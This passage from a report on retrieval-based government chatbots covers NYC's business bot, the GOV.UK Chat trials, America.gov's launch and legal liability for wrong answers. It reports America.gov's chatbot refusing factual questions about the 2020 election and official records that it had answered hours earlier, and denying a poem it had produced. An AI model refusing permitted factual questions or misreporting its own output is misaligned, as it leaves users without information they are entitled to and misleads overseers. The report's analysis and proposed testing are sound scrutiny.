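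The city said that the chatbot drew on more than 2,000 of its business web pages. That suggests retrieval, but the public record doesn't show which passages the model received for these questions. The search may have missed the relevant rules, the pages may not have contained them, or the model may not have used them. For the question about whether shops can refuse cash, it seems most likely that the model never received the rule, since card-only shops are legal in many places and the model could have based its answer on its general training. If no retrieved page supported an answer, the chatbot should have declined to give it.

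The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened the warnings. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would close it to save money.

### The GOV.UK Chat trials

Britain's Government Digital Service, which runs GOV.UK, tested its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, on invited users before offering it to the public, and published what went wrong. The chatbot uses retrieval, searching the website's pages and passing the results to a language model.

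In the findings published in January 2024, nearly 70% of surveyed users found the answers useful, and just under 65% were satisfied. The service nevertheless concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for a government website. It found a few cases of the chatbot presenting false information as fact, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. These failures therefore occurred mainly at the answering stage, where the chatbot should have asked for clarification or declined to answer, although vague questions also worsen search results.

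User satisfaction was a poor measure of accuracy here because people who ask about a rule usually don't know it and can't tell when an answer is wrong. A further trial in November 2024 offered the chatbot to up to 15,000 business users through links on 30 GOV.UK pages. The government said it had added guardrails, including some to stop the chatbot taking political positions.

### America.gov in its first two days

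The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the site's chatbot uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, draws on about 29,000 government websites, and links to the official pages behind each answer. The General Services Administration (GSA), a federal agency, runs the chatbot. Gounder's *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* quotes the promise of "simple answers only from official government sources".

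Such a promise, with links to sources, makes it very likely that the chatbot uses retrieval. But its design is not public, and links alone don't prove that the model received those pages before it answered. Users can also upload PDF files (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*), so a prompt may contain text that no government office wrote.

At first, the America.gov chatbot answered questions even where official records contradict President Trump. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that it replied that official sources did not show fraud that changed the 2020 result. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began replying that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave this reply to questions about the 2020 election and to reporters who asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

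The refusals were inconsistent and temporary. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) describes asking the question at about 9:15 the next morning and being refused, while a colleague in Arkansas was told that Biden had won. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers again. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that on the day of these refusals the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden had been the worst ever.

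In this report's terms, this looks like over-abstention, because the chatbot had given a sourced answer to the same question hours earlier. Retrieval probably worked, and something in the instructions, the model or the surrounding software led to the refusal. (The question about felonies may be different. Trump's conviction was in a New York state court, so the federal pages might not have covered it.)

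The headline on Weissert's article states that the White House made the chatbot stop, but the reported facts don't establish who changed what, or whether anyone did. David Nesting, a former federal technology official quoted by Lotz, gives several harmless explanations:

- The question may be on the borderline of what the model treats as political, so that chance decides.
- Gemini and Grok may handle it differently.
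- The site may have stored an earlier reply and sent it again, which America.gov says it can do for up to two hours.

Chance or a difference between the models could explain why two people got different answers at the same time. If the chatbot reused stored replies, many users could have received the same chance refusal, making it look like a new policy. A deliberate change is also possible, and a new instruction would explain why the refusals began so suddenly. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, told Lotz that guardrails could also be aligning the output with what the president or his party wants. The GSA did not immediately respond to questions about the guardrails.

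Lotz reports that rewording the question sometimes brought a different reply, but the chatbot also refused to answer when asked what official documents say about 6 January 2021.

Under a better rule, the chatbot would decline requests for opinions but still answer questions about official records. An operator could test the rule by asking each question fifty times in new conversations, with stored replies switched off, and then publish the rule with the results.

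The America.gov chatbot also produced a strange poem when users typed "play Minecraft". Dent (2026) writes in *The US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist* that the chatbot then denied having done it. Pearl (2026), in *Trump's New America.gov Chatbot Seems to Drop Acid*, calls the poem an Easter egg, a joke hidden by the developers, because everyone who tried got exactly the same text. It was therefore not a case of a model departing from its documents. The software probably recognised the phrase and sent a fixed reply. If that reply never passed through the language model, the model would have had no record of it, which might explain the denial.

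The document store is the stage most likely to cause lasting trouble. America.gov called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, although Trump had ordered the department rebranded as the Department of War a year earlier. Old and new names are bound to coexist across thousands of websites. America.gov's health answers cite agencies under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and Gounder found both right and wrong answers among 37 health questions. If an agency publishes a false claim, a chatbot restricted to official sources will repeat it and link to the source.

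### Who is liable for a wrong answer

In *Moffatt*, Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found the airline liable, holding that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that the customer reasonably relied on that information and lost money. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal decides small claims and its rulings don't bind other courts, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the chatbot's technology, so it would also apply to a chatbot that uses retrieval.

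Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. An operator that relies on source links for protection, such as a university, may therefore still be responsible for its chatbot's errors, even if a careful student could find them by following the link.

People who get wrong answers from the US government have far less protection. The law that allows citizens to sue federal agencies for negligence excludes claims for misrepresentation. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Staff gave him an outdated form and a rule that Congress had already replaced. He followed the old rule and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that wrong advice can't entitle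 anyone to money that the law does not provide. An American who loses a benefit after following a superseded rule from America.gov probably couldn't recover it either. This will matter more from 2027, when the site is due to handle applications and renewals.

Whether a university is responsible for its chatbot's mistakes depends on the country and on the contract with the student. A university can reduce the uncertainty by deciding in advance to honour any deadline its chatbot gives by mistake, where the law allows. It also needs to keep the conversations and the retrieved passages so that both sides can establish what the chatbot wrote, as Moffatt could with a screenshot.

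Disclaimers have achieved little so far. *Moffatt* did not test one, because Air Canada relied on the linked page rather than a warning in the chat. New York's chatbot carried a warning from the start that it might produce incorrect content, and the city later told users not to treat its answers as legal advice. Neither warning corrected the answers, so a shop owner who refused cash on the chatbot's advice would still have broken the law. The Markup even found that the chatbot, when asked, answered that people could use it for professional business advice.

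Britain's Government Digital Service found that some users of GOV.UK Chat underestimated or dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. That trust can weaken the effect of a general warning. Such a warning also doesn't help users decide which answers to check, because it appears beside right and wrong answers alike. A specific note, such as "This deadline is for physics students who enrolled after March 2026", lets a student check whether the answer applies to them.
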